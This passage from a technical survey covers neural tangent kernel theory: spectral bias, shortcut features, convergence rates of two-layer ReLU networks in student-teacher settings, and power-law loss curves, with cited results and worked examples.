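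Depth changes the kernel's eigenvalues more at low frequencies than at high ones. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, computed the eigenvalues for deep ReLU networks and found that they eventually decay at the same rate at every depth. At low frequencies they decay more slowly in deeper networks, which should therefore learn frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5. This is consistent with a theorem by Bietti and Bach that, for uniform data on a sphere, the kernels of deep and shallow networks can represent the same functions. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) review the theorem in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*.

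### Uneven data

H averages over the data, so regions with more data contribute more to it. Suppose the density of inputs near some point of the circle is r times the uniform density. A high-frequency wave there then decays at a rate of about

λ ≈ r/(π²k²).

Where the data are four times as dense, the network learns a given frequency four times as fast, or twice the frequency at the same speed. Each eigenfunction has a single eigenvalue, so its local frequency must grow in proportion to the square root of the density. In 2020, Basri and colleagues derived such eigenfunctions for piecewise constant densities on the circle. They proved that learning a pure wave of frequency k takes time of order k²/p*, up to logarithmic factors, where p* is the lowest density on the circle.

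Basri and colleagues then trained a two-layer network on three arcs with densities in the ratio 1:2:4. The median ratios of the learning speeds were 1:1.96:3.89. On a sphere divided into two halves, density ratios of 2, 3 and 4 gave speed ratios of only 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99. They attributed the shortfall to the sampling of points, but had no theorem for the sphere to compare with. Real data are usually clustered, rather than having constant density on each of a few pieces. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that the bias towards low frequencies persists with non-uniform data, using a quadrature rule, which weights the data points so that sums over them approximate integrals.

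Whether a pattern counts as "low frequency" for a network depends on where the data lie, the activation function, the offsets and the depth. The pattern's eigenvalue reflects their combined effect.

### Finite networks and finite data

The formulas above assume infinitely many neurons and data points. Cao and colleagues proved that a two-layer network of finite width still learns the leading modes at nearly the predicted rates. The required width and number of examples depend on how small the eigenvalues of those modes are and how far they are from the next ones. A fairly narrow network can learn the low-frequency part of a target even if it cannot fit the rest.

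That theorem concerns errors on the training points. Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, compare the network with the ideal solution exp(−Ht)u(0) over the whole input distribution. At each time t up to a chosen T, the mean squared gap is at most t²ε if the width is of order T⁴/ε² and the number of examples is of order T²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. For fixed T, the width can therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of examples, whereas most earlier proofs needed it to grow as a higher power of that number. The result covers convolutional and residual networks but not ReLU activations, because it requires a twice-differentiable activation.

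Their proof uses the fact that the parameter side and the data side share a spectrum. The Gauss-Newton matrix at initialisation has few large eigenvalues, so only a few directions in parameter space change the output much, and the number of examples only has to be large compared with the number of these directions. Learning every mode down to eigenvalue λ still takes a time of order 1/λ, and the sufficient width and number of examples grow as λ⁻⁸ and λ⁻⁶, so halving λ multiplies them by 256 and 64. The experiments on the circle suggest that far smaller widths and numbers of examples than these guarantees require are enough.

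On the circle, Kalvankar obtains explicit errors for any fixed set of low frequencies. They shrink as 1/√n with the number of random data points n and as 1/√N with the number of neurons N, as long as the kernel keeps its initial value. For a wave of frequency k, the average initial decay rate on the training points is

(1 − 1/n)λₖ + κ(0)/n.

The extra term arises because every point also corrects its own output. Once n is a few hundred, this correction is small only for low frequencies, though Kalvankar calls it small in general. With κ(0) = 1.5 and n = 1,000, the rate for k = 8 rises from 0.0017 to 0.0032. Nearly half of the initial progress on the training points therefore comes from each point's effect on itself, which would occur even if the labels were pure noise.

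To check whether the eigenvalues cause the difference in speed, Kalvankar divided each low-frequency mode's rate by its predicted eigenvalue. In a simulation of the fixed-kernel equation with 4,096 points, this made modes that had decayed at very different speeds decay at similar ones. The prediction failed in narrow networks whose kernel changed during training.

### Early stopping as a filter

Independent noise in the labels spreads its energy evenly over all the modes of the kernel matrix. A smooth target is concentrated in a few modes with large eigenvalues, which training fits first, so stopping early leaves most of the noise unfitted.

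Suppose a network is trained on noisy labels of cos φ at 1,000 evenly spaced points. After 13 time units, it has learned 99% of the target's amplitude and a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of each noise mode. The squares of these fractions sum to about 3.9 over the 1,000 modes, so the output contains about 0.4% of the noise energy. If the target is cos 8φ, reaching the same accuracy takes about 2,700 time units, and the output then contains 3.4% of the noise energy. If training continued until the network fit every label, the output would contain all of the noise.

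Basri and colleagues illustrated the same effect by training a convolutional network on MNIST digits after changing half of the labels at random. Its accuracy on correctly labelled test images rose sharply, then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels. They did not measure the kernel's eigenfunctions in this experiment, so it supports the filter picture only indirectly.

Uneven data make the filter less selective. In one example from the 2020 paper by Basri and colleagues, the target was the sum of a slow wave and a fast wave on a circle, with dense data on one half and sparse data on the other. The network took 40 epochs to fit the slow wave in the sparse half. By then it had also fitted most of the fast wave in the dense half. If the fast wave had been noise, no single stopping time would have suited both halves.

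### Shortcut features

A large eigenvalue does not make a pattern useful. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) studies shortcuts, which are features that predict the labels in the training data but not elsewhere. In the Waterbirds data set, for example, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear in front of water. A network can do well on these images by using the background.

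Lim and colleagues analyse a linear network, whose kernel is proportional to the inner product of two inputs. Their data form Gaussian clusters with shares πⱼ, means μⱼ and variances σⱼ². If the means are at right angles, the direction of cluster j has eigenvalue

λⱼ = πⱼ‖μⱼ‖² + Σ πᵢσᵢ².

Two clusters with means of length 1, variance 0.1 and shares of 95% and 5% have eigenvalues of 1.05 and 0.15, so the network learns the direction of the common cluster seven times as fast. Longer training does not remove the imbalance, because at the minimum of the squared loss the two directions have weights of size πⱼ‖μⱼ‖/λⱼ, or 0.90 and 0.33. This lasting imbalance comes from the spread within the clusters. Without spread, both weights would be 1, and the shares would affect only the speed of learning.

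Lim and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, that had been pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. On balanced test images from Waterbirds, it recognised 93% of the waterbirds in front of water but only 47% of those in front of land. To connect such failures with the kernel, they scored how strongly a set of labels aligns with the kernel's top eigenvectors, where a higher score means faster learning. In a version of MNIST where colour predicts the label, the shortcut labels scored 0.098 ± 0.013 higher than the true labels. On Waterbirds, the difference was 0.015 ± 0.045 under cross-entropy, which is too uncertain to count as evidence, and a clearer 0.018 ± 0.008 under squared loss. For the photographs, they also defined the shortcut labels from the network's own test predictions, so the comparison is partly circular.

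Earlier training can reverse the order. On photographs of cats and dogs in which fur colour predicted the animal, an untrained ResNet-18 aligned better with the shortcut. The version trained on ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs, aligned better with the true labels, and its predictions followed them more closely. The alignment score can also fail to reveal a shortcut. When Lim and colleagues shrank the birds and used an untrained network, it first learned to classify every bird as a landbird, the more common class. The background labels scored lower than the true labels throughout, yet the final predictions followed the background more closely.

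### The whole spectrum for random data

For random inputs with many coordinates, mathematicians can describe all the eigenvalues at once. The kernel matrix of a two-layer network is the sum of a part from the output weights, called the conjugate kernel, and a part from the input weights. Early results assume that the number of examples n, the number of coordinates d and the number of neurons N grow in proportion. Benigni and Paquette (2025), in *Eigenvalue Distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the Quadratic Scaling*, summarise these results as showing that the input weights only add a constant to every eigenvalue of the conjugate kernel. This holds only if the activation function has an average slope of zero. For a ReLU with output weights of variance 1, the input weights also add a quarter of the matrix of inner products between the inputs.

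Benigni and Paquette let the number of examples n grow in proportion to dN, with N proportional to d, so n grows as d² and the network has about as many parameters as examples. Each example's gradient with respect to the input weights has dN entries. Benigni and Paquette prove that the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix have the same limiting distribution as if these gradients were independent random vectors with a suitable covariance. The Marchenko-Pastur map, which turns the spectrum of a true covariance matrix into that of a matrix estimated from samples, then gives this limiting distribution.

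The result is simplest for tanh neurons with output weights of 1 or −1. Let γ = n/(dN), and let β² be the variance of the derivative of tanh at a standard normal input. Before division by n, nearly all the non-zero eigenvalues lie between β²(1 − √γ)² and β²(1 + √γ)². At γ = ¼, the top of this range is nine times the bottom. As γ approaches 1, the bottom falls to zero and some errors disappear extremely slowly. Le Cun and colleagues found the same slowdown in a linear neuron with as many examples as inputs. At γ = 4, about three quarters of the eigenvalues are zero, so the initial kernel cannot remove most patterns of error.

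A few eigenvalues lie outside this range. The average slope of tanh contributes about d of them, each of order n/d, and their eigenvectors are linear functions of the input. The network learns these functions first, faster than the rest by a factor of order N. Benigni and Paquette leave these outliers for later work. Their theorem also excludes structured data and the ReLU, whose derivative jumps.

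Bowman and Montúfar computed the kernel's spectrum on real images, using 2,000 at a time, for a convolutional network on MNIST and a two-layer network on CIFAR-10. Both spectra had a few very large eigenvalues followed by a long tail of small ones. St-Arnaud and colleagues review proofs that the eigenvalues fall as a power of their rank, first for data on a sphere and later for more general domains. Such a tail shapes the whole loss curve. They also describe Karhadkar and colleagues' lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue, which holds for any data set whose points are far enough apart. As the data set grows, the points crowd together, so the bound can approach zero.

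## 2019: exponential convergence to solutions made of a few neurons

If all the neurons of a trained network are at a few positions, its tangent kernel has few non-zero eigenvalues, at most one for each parameter at each position. Most possible errors then have eigenvalue zero. Chizat proved in an analysis first released in 2019 that training can still converge exponentially. This is because networks close to such a solution make only certain kinds of error, and a penalty on large weights can remove the errors that the kernel does not.

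### A penalty on mass

The output of a neuron is r²φ(x;θ), where θ is its position and r² its mass. For a ReLU neuron with output weight a and input weights w, the position is the direction of w together with the sign of a, and the mass is |a|‖w‖. Chizat adds λ times the average mass to the loss, where λ is the penalty strength, not an eigenvalue. For ReLU neurons this amounts to ordinary weight decay, since ½λ(a² + ‖w‖²) equals λ|a|‖w‖ when |a| = ‖w‖ and is larger otherwise.

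With the penalty, adding a unit of mass at θ changes the loss by

Ψ_λ(θ) = λ − E[u(x) φ(x;θ)].

At the minimiser, Ψ_λ is nonnegative everywhere and zero at every position that carries mass. At each of these positions, u therefore has inner product λ with φ, so some residual must remain.

A network without an activation function illustrates all the quantities in the theory. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, let the target be x₁, and let a neuron with mass r² and angle θ output r²(x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ). For λ between 0 and 1, the minimiser has all its mass at θ = 0, and the average mass per neuron is 1 − λ. The residual is λx₁, and Ψ_λ(θ) = λ(1 − cos θ), which is zero only at θ = 0.

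### K and the local curvature

Suppose the solution has mass rᵢ² at each of the positions θ₁, …, θₘ, averaged over the whole network. Changing the mass or the position of the neurons at θᵢ changes the output in proportion to the features

2rᵢφ(x;θᵢ) and rᵢ∇φ(x;θᵢ).

Each entry of Chizat's matrix K is the product of two of these features, averaged over the data. K is the same matrix JᵀJ/n as in linear least squares, and it is also the kernel ∇θ∇θ′U evaluated only at the solution's neurons. It has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the tangent kernel at the solution, and at a zero-error solution K would be the whole curvature.

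The penalty leaves a residual, which adds a local curvature at each position,

Qᵢ = ∇²Ψ_λ(θᵢ) = −E[u(x) ∇²φ(x;θᵢ)].

Chizat calls this matrix H, but this report uses H for the tangent kernel. The matrix has no negative eigenvalues because θᵢ is a minimum of Ψ_λ. In the mass direction, the curvatures of the penalty and the residual part cancel, so Qᵢ acts only on positions.

In the linear example, K is diagonal, with entries 4(1 − λ) for mass and 1 − λ for angle. The local curvature is λ.

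### Average displacement and spread

A wide network usually has many neurons near each θᵢ, and they need not coincide. Let b list the errors in each cluster's total mass and average position, suitably scaled, and let Σᵢ be the covariance matrix of the positions within cluster i. Chizat shows that, to leading order, the penalised loss exceeds its minimum by

½ bᵀ(K + Q)b + ½ Σᵢ rᵢ² tr(ΣᵢQᵢ) + ∫ Ψ_λ(θ) ν(dθ).

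Q combines all the Qᵢ in one matrix, ν is the distribution of mass, and the integral covers only neurons outside the clusters. If each cluster contains a single neuron and no neurons lie outside, only the first term remains, which is the usual Taylor expansion.

K does not appear in the spread term because displacements in opposite directions cancel in the output to first order, leaving a change proportional to the square of the spread. This change times the residual gives the term with Qᵢ. If the residual is zero, the change affects the loss only through its own square, which is of fourth order in the spread.

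In the linear example with λ = 0.01, turning every neuron by 0.1 radians raises the penalised loss by about 0.005. Turning half of them by 0.1 radians one way and the other half by the same angle the other way raises it by only about 0.00006. The corresponding decay rates near the solution are as follows.

| Error | Rate | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total mass | 4(1 − λ) | 3.6 | 3.96 | 4 |
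| Average angle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread of the angles | λ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Mass of a neuron at θ = π | 8λ | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0 |

With λ = 0.01, the average angle falls to 1% of its initial size in 4.6 time units, while the spread takes 460 units to shrink by the same factor. A stronger penalty gathers the neurons faster but leaves a larger error, which in this example is a squared loss of λ²/2.

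### From curvature to an exponential rate

The same local quantities determine the size of the gradient. Its squared norm, averaged over the neurons, is to leading order

bᵀ(K + Q)²b + Σᵢ rᵢ² tr(ΣᵢQᵢ²),

plus a contribution from the neurons outside the clusters. Along a direction with curvature h, a displacement z contributes ½hz² to the excess loss and h²z² to the squared gradient, which is 2h times as much. If every relevant curvature is at least c, then

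squared gradient ≥ 2c × excess loss.

This is a Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality. Under gradient flow, the penalised loss falls at a rate equal to the squared gradient, so its excess over the minimum falls at least as fast as exp(−2ct). The value of c depends on the smallest eigenvalues of K + Q and of the Qᵢ, and on how far Ψ_λ stays above zero away from the solution.

Chizat proves that, for some c > 0, this inequality holds for every distribution whose penalised loss is below a certain threshold. The distribution can have any number of neurons, or even be continuous, as long as the minimiser is a finite set of neurons. (When the minimiser has a continuous density, Chizat and colleagues prove polynomial rates instead.) The distance to the minimiser, which combines movement with changes in mass, is at most a constant times the square root of the excess loss, so the neurons converge exponentially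 too.

The theorem requires several conditions, and only some of them depend on known quantities.

| Condition | Possible to check before training? |
|---|---|
| φ has smooth second derivatives in θ | Yes, and the ReLU fails |
| The loss is convex in the output, and strictly curved at the solution | Yes, and the squared loss qualifies |
| The minimiser is unique and has finitely many positions | In some problems |
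| K has no zero eigenvalue | Yes, if the kernel built from φ and its gradient is positive definite |
| No Qᵢ has a zero eigenvalue | Usually not, since Qᵢ depends on the final residual |
| Ψ_λ is zero only at the solution's positions | Usually not, for the same reason |

For some signal-processing problems, researchers have proved in advance that the last two conditions hold. For two-layer networks with many inputs, Chizat did not know how to verify them, and he saw the local theory mainly as an explanation of what happens in experiments.

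### Reaching the local region

Chizat also proves convergence from further away, under the same conditions. The initial neurons must cover the space of positions densely, and at first the positions must move much more slowly than the masses change. While the positions are nearly fixed, training only redistributes mass, which is a convex problem. This lowers the loss below the threshold where the exponential phase begins. The number of training steps grows only as log(1/ε) for a final accuracy ε, but the number of neurons needed grows exponentially with the dimension of θ.

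In Chizat's experiments, the ratio of the two speeds had no clear effect on success. Convergence was exponential whenever λ was positive, and faster for larger λ. One problem was to recover three spikes from a blurred signal. Three particles that started near the solution converged quickly, but adding a fourth slowed convergence to roughly the rate seen with 20 particles. In another problem, a network learned from data generated by a five-neuron network with 20 weights per neuron. Five neurons converged much like a larger number, which Chizat took as a sign that the average displacements dominated the error.

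Later work modifies the algorithm. *Fast Spawn&Prune (FS&P)* (2026) proves global convergence for a stochastic version that creates and removes particles during training. *Riemannian Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Models with unknown diagonal covariances* (2026) adapts the method to fitting Gaussian mixtures with an unknown number of components.

### When the penalty goes to zero

With signed output weights, Ψ_λ flattens out as λ goes to zero. The residual becomes proportional to λ, and Chizat shows, using earlier results on sparse recovery, that to leading order

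K → K₀, Q ≈ λQ₀, Ψ_λ ≈ λΨ₀.

As the penalty λ goes to zero, the tangent-kernel part of the curvature approaches a fixed limit, while the local curvature and the pull on stray neurons both shrink in proportion to λ. So if the limits satisfy the non-degeneracy conditions, the exponential rate for surplus neurons is of order λ, and it disappears without a penalty. A network with exactly one neuron per position has no spread, so it keeps its exponential rate.

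In the linear example, the loss falls exponentially even without a penalty, and the neurons remain spread out because their outputs can still add up to x₁. Spread-out ReLU neurons leave an error, because two that point in different directions cannot add up to a single ReLU neuron.

### Two neurons learning one

Researchers often study this problem with a student network that learns from the outputs of a smaller teacher network. Suppose the teacher is a single ReLU neuron, max(x₁,0), and the inputs have independent standard normal coordinates. The student averages two ReLU neurons with output weights fixed at 1 and input weights (1, δ) and (1, −δ). The average of these input weights matches the teacher's (1, 0), so for small δ the error comes only from their spread around that average.

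The student differs from the teacher only where at least one student neuron is active and the other is not. These inputs lie in a wedge of angle 2δ, and the error there is of order δ, so the mean squared error is of order δ² × δ = δ³. An exact calculation gives

L ≈ δ³/(6π), dδ/dt ≈ −δ²/(2π).

The spread therefore falls as 2π/t and the loss as 4π²/(3t³). Reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the loss by a factor of 1,000 and takes about 570 time units. The next thousandfold reduction takes about 5,700. By contrast, an error in the average weights decays exponentially at rate ½, so its contribution to the loss falls by a factor of 1,000 every 6.9 time units.

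The tangent kernel explains the difference. When both neurons coincide with the teacher, its non-zero eigenvalues all equal ½, but their eigenfunctions don't include the kind of error that the neurons' spread produces. While the neurons are slightly apart, the kernel removes this error at an effective rate of 3δ/(4π), which goes to zero with δ. The non-zero eigenvalues at the solution therefore can't be used to predict how fast the last part of the loss disappears.

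Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, analysed a symmetric pair like this one and then proved the same rate for two or more student neurons. From small random initial weights, gradient descent reduces the loss to at most a constant times t⁻³. They also proved that under gradient flow the loss almost never falls faster than t⁻³. With a single student neuron, the loss converges exponentially.

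Xu and Du's proof follows the neurons through three phases. The neurons first turn towards the teacher while they are still short. They then grow until their sum nearly matches the teacher, and the error in this sum shrinks exponentially. In the last phase, only the slow error remains. For the lower bound, Xu and Du track the distances between the neurons in directions perpendicular to the teacher and show that these distances shrink no faster than 1/t.

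Convergence is still exponential if all the students start with identical weights or all start in the teacher's direction, but a random start has probability zero of doing either. The guarantee for n students requires initial weights of order n⁻⁴²²⁶, which is about 10⁻¹²⁷² for two neurons. In the experiments, initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 were small enough to show the slowdown for every n above one that was tested.

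The power of t depends on the kink in the ReLU. With a smooth activation, the spread δ changes the output by order δ² and the loss by order δ⁴. The spread then shrinks as t^(−1/2), so the loss falls as t⁻². Xu and Du report that Richert and colleagues observed this rate in experiments with the error function, a smooth S-shaped activation.

### Teachers with several neurons

Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021), in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, had already proved convergence without a penalty for teachers with any number of neurons. Once the loss is below a threshold, gradient descent reduces it to zero, and every student neuron ends up in the direction of a teacher neuron. The threshold and the guaranteed speed depend on the teacher but not on the number of student neurons.

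Their proof also separates average displacement from spread. They assign each student neuron to the nearest teacher neuron and split the residual into a part that depends only on each group's weighted sum and a part that comes from differences within the group. The squared size of the first part is a quadratic form whose matrix is the Hessian of a network with one student per teacher, so it has the same role as K. With k teacher neurons separated by angles of at least Δ, its smallest eigenvalue is at least of order (Δ/k)³. Teacher neurons in similar directions are therefore hard to tell apart even without surplus students.

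Zhou and colleagues use the absolute value instead of the ReLU, and only positive output weights. With the ReLU, a student network can reach zero error without matching the teacher's neurons. For example, if three teacher neurons have weight vectors that sum to zero, three student neurons with the opposite vectors compute the same function. With signed output weights, two neurons with the same weight vector and opposite output weights cancel, whatever that vector is.

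The guaranteed rate is 1/t, slower than the t⁻³ that Xu and Du later proved for one teacher neuron. Both proofs show that moving straight towards some solution lowers the loss L at first, with a slope of at least order L divided by the distance to that solution. The size of the gradient is therefore at least of that order. Zhou and colleagues allow any solution, even one far away, while Xu and Du choose one within a distance of order L^(1/3).

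| Result | Distance to a solution | Gradient at least of order | Guaranteed decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chizat, λ > 0 | L^(1/2) | L^(1/2) | exponential |
| Xu and Du | L^(1/3) | L^(2/3) | t⁻³ |
| Zhou and colleagues | constant | L | t⁻¹ |

In Chizat's case, L is the excess of the penalised loss. The stronger bound also limits how far the neurons travel. In Xu and Du's proof, the gradient falls as 1/t², so the neurons travel a finite total distance and no student neuron can shrink to zero, where the loss is not smooth. A gradient of order 1/t would not rule out such shrinking.

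*How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (Zhou and Ge, 2024) brings back the penalty to handle ReLU neurons with signed output weights. Weight decay shrinks neurons that cancel each other and gathers the rest around the teacher's directions. To prove that the neurons gather, Zhou and Ge construct a function of the neuron's direction that equals 1 or −1 at each teacher neuron, according to its sign, and moves towards zero at least quadratically with the angle from that teacher neuron. This function serves the same purpose as the non-degeneracy of Chizat's Ψ₀, but Zhou and Ge prove that it exists when the teacher neurons' directions are well separated. It follows that the sum of each neuron's mass times its squared angle to the nearest teacher neuron is at most of order (excess loss)/λ, which is the same dependence on λ as in Chizat's spread term.

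A fixed penalty would leave an error of order λ², so Zhou and Ge halve λ each time training has nearly converged. Their lower bound on the squared gradient, (excess loss)⁴/λ², implies that reaching an excess of order λ² takes a time of order λ⁻⁴ at most. Bringing the unpenalised loss down to ε requires λ² to be about ε, so the total time is at most of order 1/ε². This guarantee is much weaker than an exponential rate, though actual training may be faster than it implies.

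The full algorithm must also reach the local region. One large gradient step finds the subspace that contains the teacher's directions, and solving a convex problem then adjusts the size of each neuron. Zhou and Ge use this second step because nobody had proved convergence for the middle stage of ordinary training of both layers. The last stage learns the exact directions. If the directions stayed fixed after the first step, the network would need more and more neurons as the required error shrank.

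*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) describes the middle stage of ordinary training in a small case. From small initial weights, both student neurons first turn towards the bisector of the teacher's directions and grow there until they approach a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not minimal. They separate only after leaving the saddle point.

### Surplus neurons without the slowdown

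Surplus neurons do not always gather around the teacher. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) describes a setting in which one student neuron can align with the teacher while the others' contributions fall to zero. In the limiting form of the dynamics, these other neurons remain at a non-zero angle to the teacher. Near this state, a positive Gram matrix (a matrix of inner products, like K) controls the selected neuron's size and angle and the total contribution of the rest. The initial scale of the weights determines the final arrangement.

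Finite data can also restore an exponential rate. In the example with two students, the slow error comes only from inputs between the two kinks. A finite data set eventually has no inputs there, unless some lie exactly on the teacher's kink, and the remaining problem on the data is linear. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) proves exponential convergence for n training points when the input dimension is of order n², which makes the inputs nearly orthogonal. About log n neurons are enough. For exactly orthogonal inputs, the rate is between order 1/n and order 1/√n. The result applies only to the training points, and its proof does not require targets generated by a teacher network.

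## 2021 to 2026: from the eigenvalue distribution to the shape of the loss curve

When the data fill a continuous region, the tangent kernel usually has infinitely many eigenvalues, and they approach zero. In the fixed-kernel regime, each mode still decays exponentially, but the total loss need not.

### Why one exponential rate cannot cover every error

There is no positive r for which the loss falls at least as fast as exp(−rt), up to a constant factor, from every starting error. Because the eigenvalues approach zero, for any such r some mode has an eigenvalue λ with 2λ < r. If the starting error lies entirely in that mode, the loss falls as exp(−2λt), which is slower than exp(−rt).

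The same problem arises for a single error with components in infinitely many modes. For any rate r > 0, one of these modes eventually keeps the loss above exp(−rt). The loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and the curve's shape depends on how the error is spread over the modes.

### From two exponents to a power law

Number the modes n = 1, 2, 3, … in order of decreasing eigenvalue, and let cₙ² be the squared starting error in mode n. Suppose that for large n

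λₙ ≈ Λn^(−ν),
cₙ² + cₙ₊₁² + … ≈ Kn^(−κ).

The exponent ν describes how fast the eigenvalues fall, and κ describes how little of the error lies in the late modes. (Here κ is not the condition number.) By time t, the squared error in mode n has shrunk by the factor exp(−2λₙt). Training has almost removed the modes for which 2λₙt is much larger than 1, and has hardly touched those for which it is much smaller. The boundary between them, where 2λₙt = 1, is at

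n* = (2Λt)^(1/ν).

The remaining loss is about half the squared error beyond this boundary:

L(t) ≈ ½K(n*)^(−κ) = ½K(2Λt)^(−κ/ν).

Treating the boundary as sharp gets only the constant wrong. Velikanov and Yarotsky (2021), in *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks*, proved that the exact limit has an extra factor Γ(κ/ν + 1), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. They split the sum over modes at a number that grows slightly more slowly than n*. The modes before the split contribute an exponentially small amount, and the sum over the later ones approaches an integral.

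With ν = 2 and κ = 1, the loss falls as t^(−1/2), so a tenfold lower loss takes a hundredfold more time. These exponents describe a ReLU network with offsets that learns a square wave on the circle, with target 1 on one half and −1 on the other. The wave contains sin kφ for every odd k, with amplitude 4/(πk), so the squared error beyond frequency k falls as 1/k. The eigenvalues approach 1/(π²k²). If the network's output starts at zero, the loss is

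L(t) ≈ 1/√(2πt)

for large t. It starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.04 at t = 100 and 0.004 at t = 10,000. Reaching 0.0004 takes a million time units. By t = 100 the boundary has reached a frequency of about 4.5, and by t = 10,000 about 45.

### How dimension and smoothness set the exponents

Velikanov and Yarotsky also derived ν and κ for particular networks and targets. They assumed squared loss, gradient flow and a very wide network with offsets, which they linearised around a zero-error solution. The inputs have d coordinates and come from a smooth density that vanishes quickly at large distances. This density need not have any symmetry, unlike the uniform distributions on the circle and the sphere.

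As on the circle, the eigenvalue exponent depends on the kernel's corner where its two inputs coincide. For a ReLU network, this corner has the shape −|x − x′|. A theorem by Birman and Solomjak from 1970 then gives

ν = 1 + 1/d.

The circle is a curve, so d = 1 and ν = 2. The formula holds for ReLU networks of any depth. If the activation function is z^q for positive z and zero otherwise, the exponent becomes 1 + (2q − 1)/d, except when q is half an odd number.

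The error exponent κ depends on the target. A target that jumps across a smooth boundary, such as the indicator function of a ball (1 inside and 0 outside), has κ = 1/d. To leading order, all the remaining loss comes from near the boundary. Velikanov and Yarotsky also consider random targets drawn from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. If the target is the output of a very wide ReLU network with random weights, κ = 3/d. Dividing by ν gives loss exponents of 1/(d + 1) for the ball and 3/(d + 1) for the random network.

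| Target | d | ν | κ | Loss exponent κ/ν | Extra time for a tenfold lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 10 times |
| Random network | 4 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 46 times |
| Ball | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1,000 times |
| Ball | 4 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 100,000 times |

To test these four cases, Velikanov and Yarotsky used 10,000 inputs from a mixture of eight Gaussian distributions with random centres. They trained a network with 3,000 neurons and calculated the eigenvalues from the formula for an infinitely wide network. They report that the experiments confirm the power laws, but they only plot the measured curves beside the predicted ones. They give no fitted exponents for these targets, so readers cannot tell precisely how well the curves agree. In the plots, the eigenvalues reach their predicted slope later when d is larger, so the formula is less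 useful for a short training run on high-dimensional data.

*Explicit loss asymptotics in the gradient descent training of neural networks*, the conference version of Velikanov and Yarotsky's paper, added a test on MNIST. The fitted loss exponent was 0.26, with ν = 1.35 and κ = 0.33. The ratio κ/ν is 0.24, close to the measured 0.26, which supports the relation between the three exponents. But the theory does not predict ν and κ for MNIST. If d is set to 784, the number of pixels, the theory gives a loss exponent near zero, and so a much slower decay than the one measured. Velikanov and Yarotsky explain that real images occupy only a small part of the space of all possible images, with far fewer effective dimensions. The three fitted values are close to those for a discontinuous target with d = 3, which are 0.25, 1.33 and 0.33. This may be a coincidence, since the fits do not establish the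 dimension of the data.

The result also covers the mean-field loss near a solution. If the final distribution of ReLU neurons is smooth and falls off quickly, the tangent kernel at that distribution has the same kind of corner, and ν is again 1 + 1/d. Velikanov and Yarotsky compared this prediction with a mean-field network for d = 4, whose kernel changed considerably during training. The formula does not apply to a solution made of a few neurons, because their distribution is not smooth.

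The tangent kernel and the Hessian have the same non-zero eigenvalues at a zero-error solution, so Velikanov and Yarotsky conclude that the Hessian's eigenvalues follow the same power law as the kernel's. This is another source of near-zero curvature, in addition to the approximate symmetries that Kühn and Rosenow studied.

### When a finite training set changes the curve

A network trained on n points has only n modes on those points. The training loss can follow the power law while the boundary n* moves through these modes. Once only the slowest mode is left, the loss falls as exp(−2λmin t), where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue. *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (De Sa, Ahle and colleagues, 2026) describes the same crossover for stochastic gradient descent on a d-dimensional problem. If the share of eigenvalues below λ is proportional to λ^β, the smallest is of order d^(−1/β),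 and the decay becomes exponential after about d^(1/β) steps.

For n = 1,000 evenly spaced points on the circle, the smallest eigenvalue is about 1/n², or 10⁻⁶. The training loss for the square wave therefore stops following the power law after several hundred thousand time units, then falls by a factor of e about every 500,000 units.

The population loss, by contrast, averages over all possible inputs. Between two neighbouring training points with targets −1 and 1, the trained network's output is close to a straight line, while the true target jumps. If each jump lies halfway between two points, the population loss levels off near 1/(3n), or 0.0003, however long training continues. With noisy labels, the population loss can rise because the network fits the noise in the slow modes.

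Random points make the smallest eigenvalue even less informative. The two closest of n = 1,000 random points on the circle are typically about 2π/n² apart. Errors of opposite sign on this pair are hard to remove, as in the earlier example of two similar inputs, so the smallest eigenvalue is at most about 2/n³. This is 500 times smaller than with even spacing, but it may reflect little more than the errors on that one pair. For random points on a sphere in d-dimensional space, Cayci (2024), in *A Riemannian Optimization Perspective of the Gauss-Newton Method for Feedforward Neural Networks*, quotes bounds that place the smallest eigenvalue between orders n^(−1−4/(d−1)) and n^(−1−2/(d−1)), up to logarithmic factors.

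A proof that relies on the smallest eigenvalue bounds the loss at the training points, but gives no useful rate for the population loss as the data set grows. Nitanda and Suzuki (2020) therefore avoid using that eigenvalue in *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime*. They show that, for any given number of steps, a sufficiently wide two-layer network stays close to its fixed-kernel approximation on essentially all inputs. The speed of learning then depends on the whole sequence of eigenvalues and on how the target function is spread over the corresponding eigenfunctions.

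### Mini-batch noise and step-size schedules

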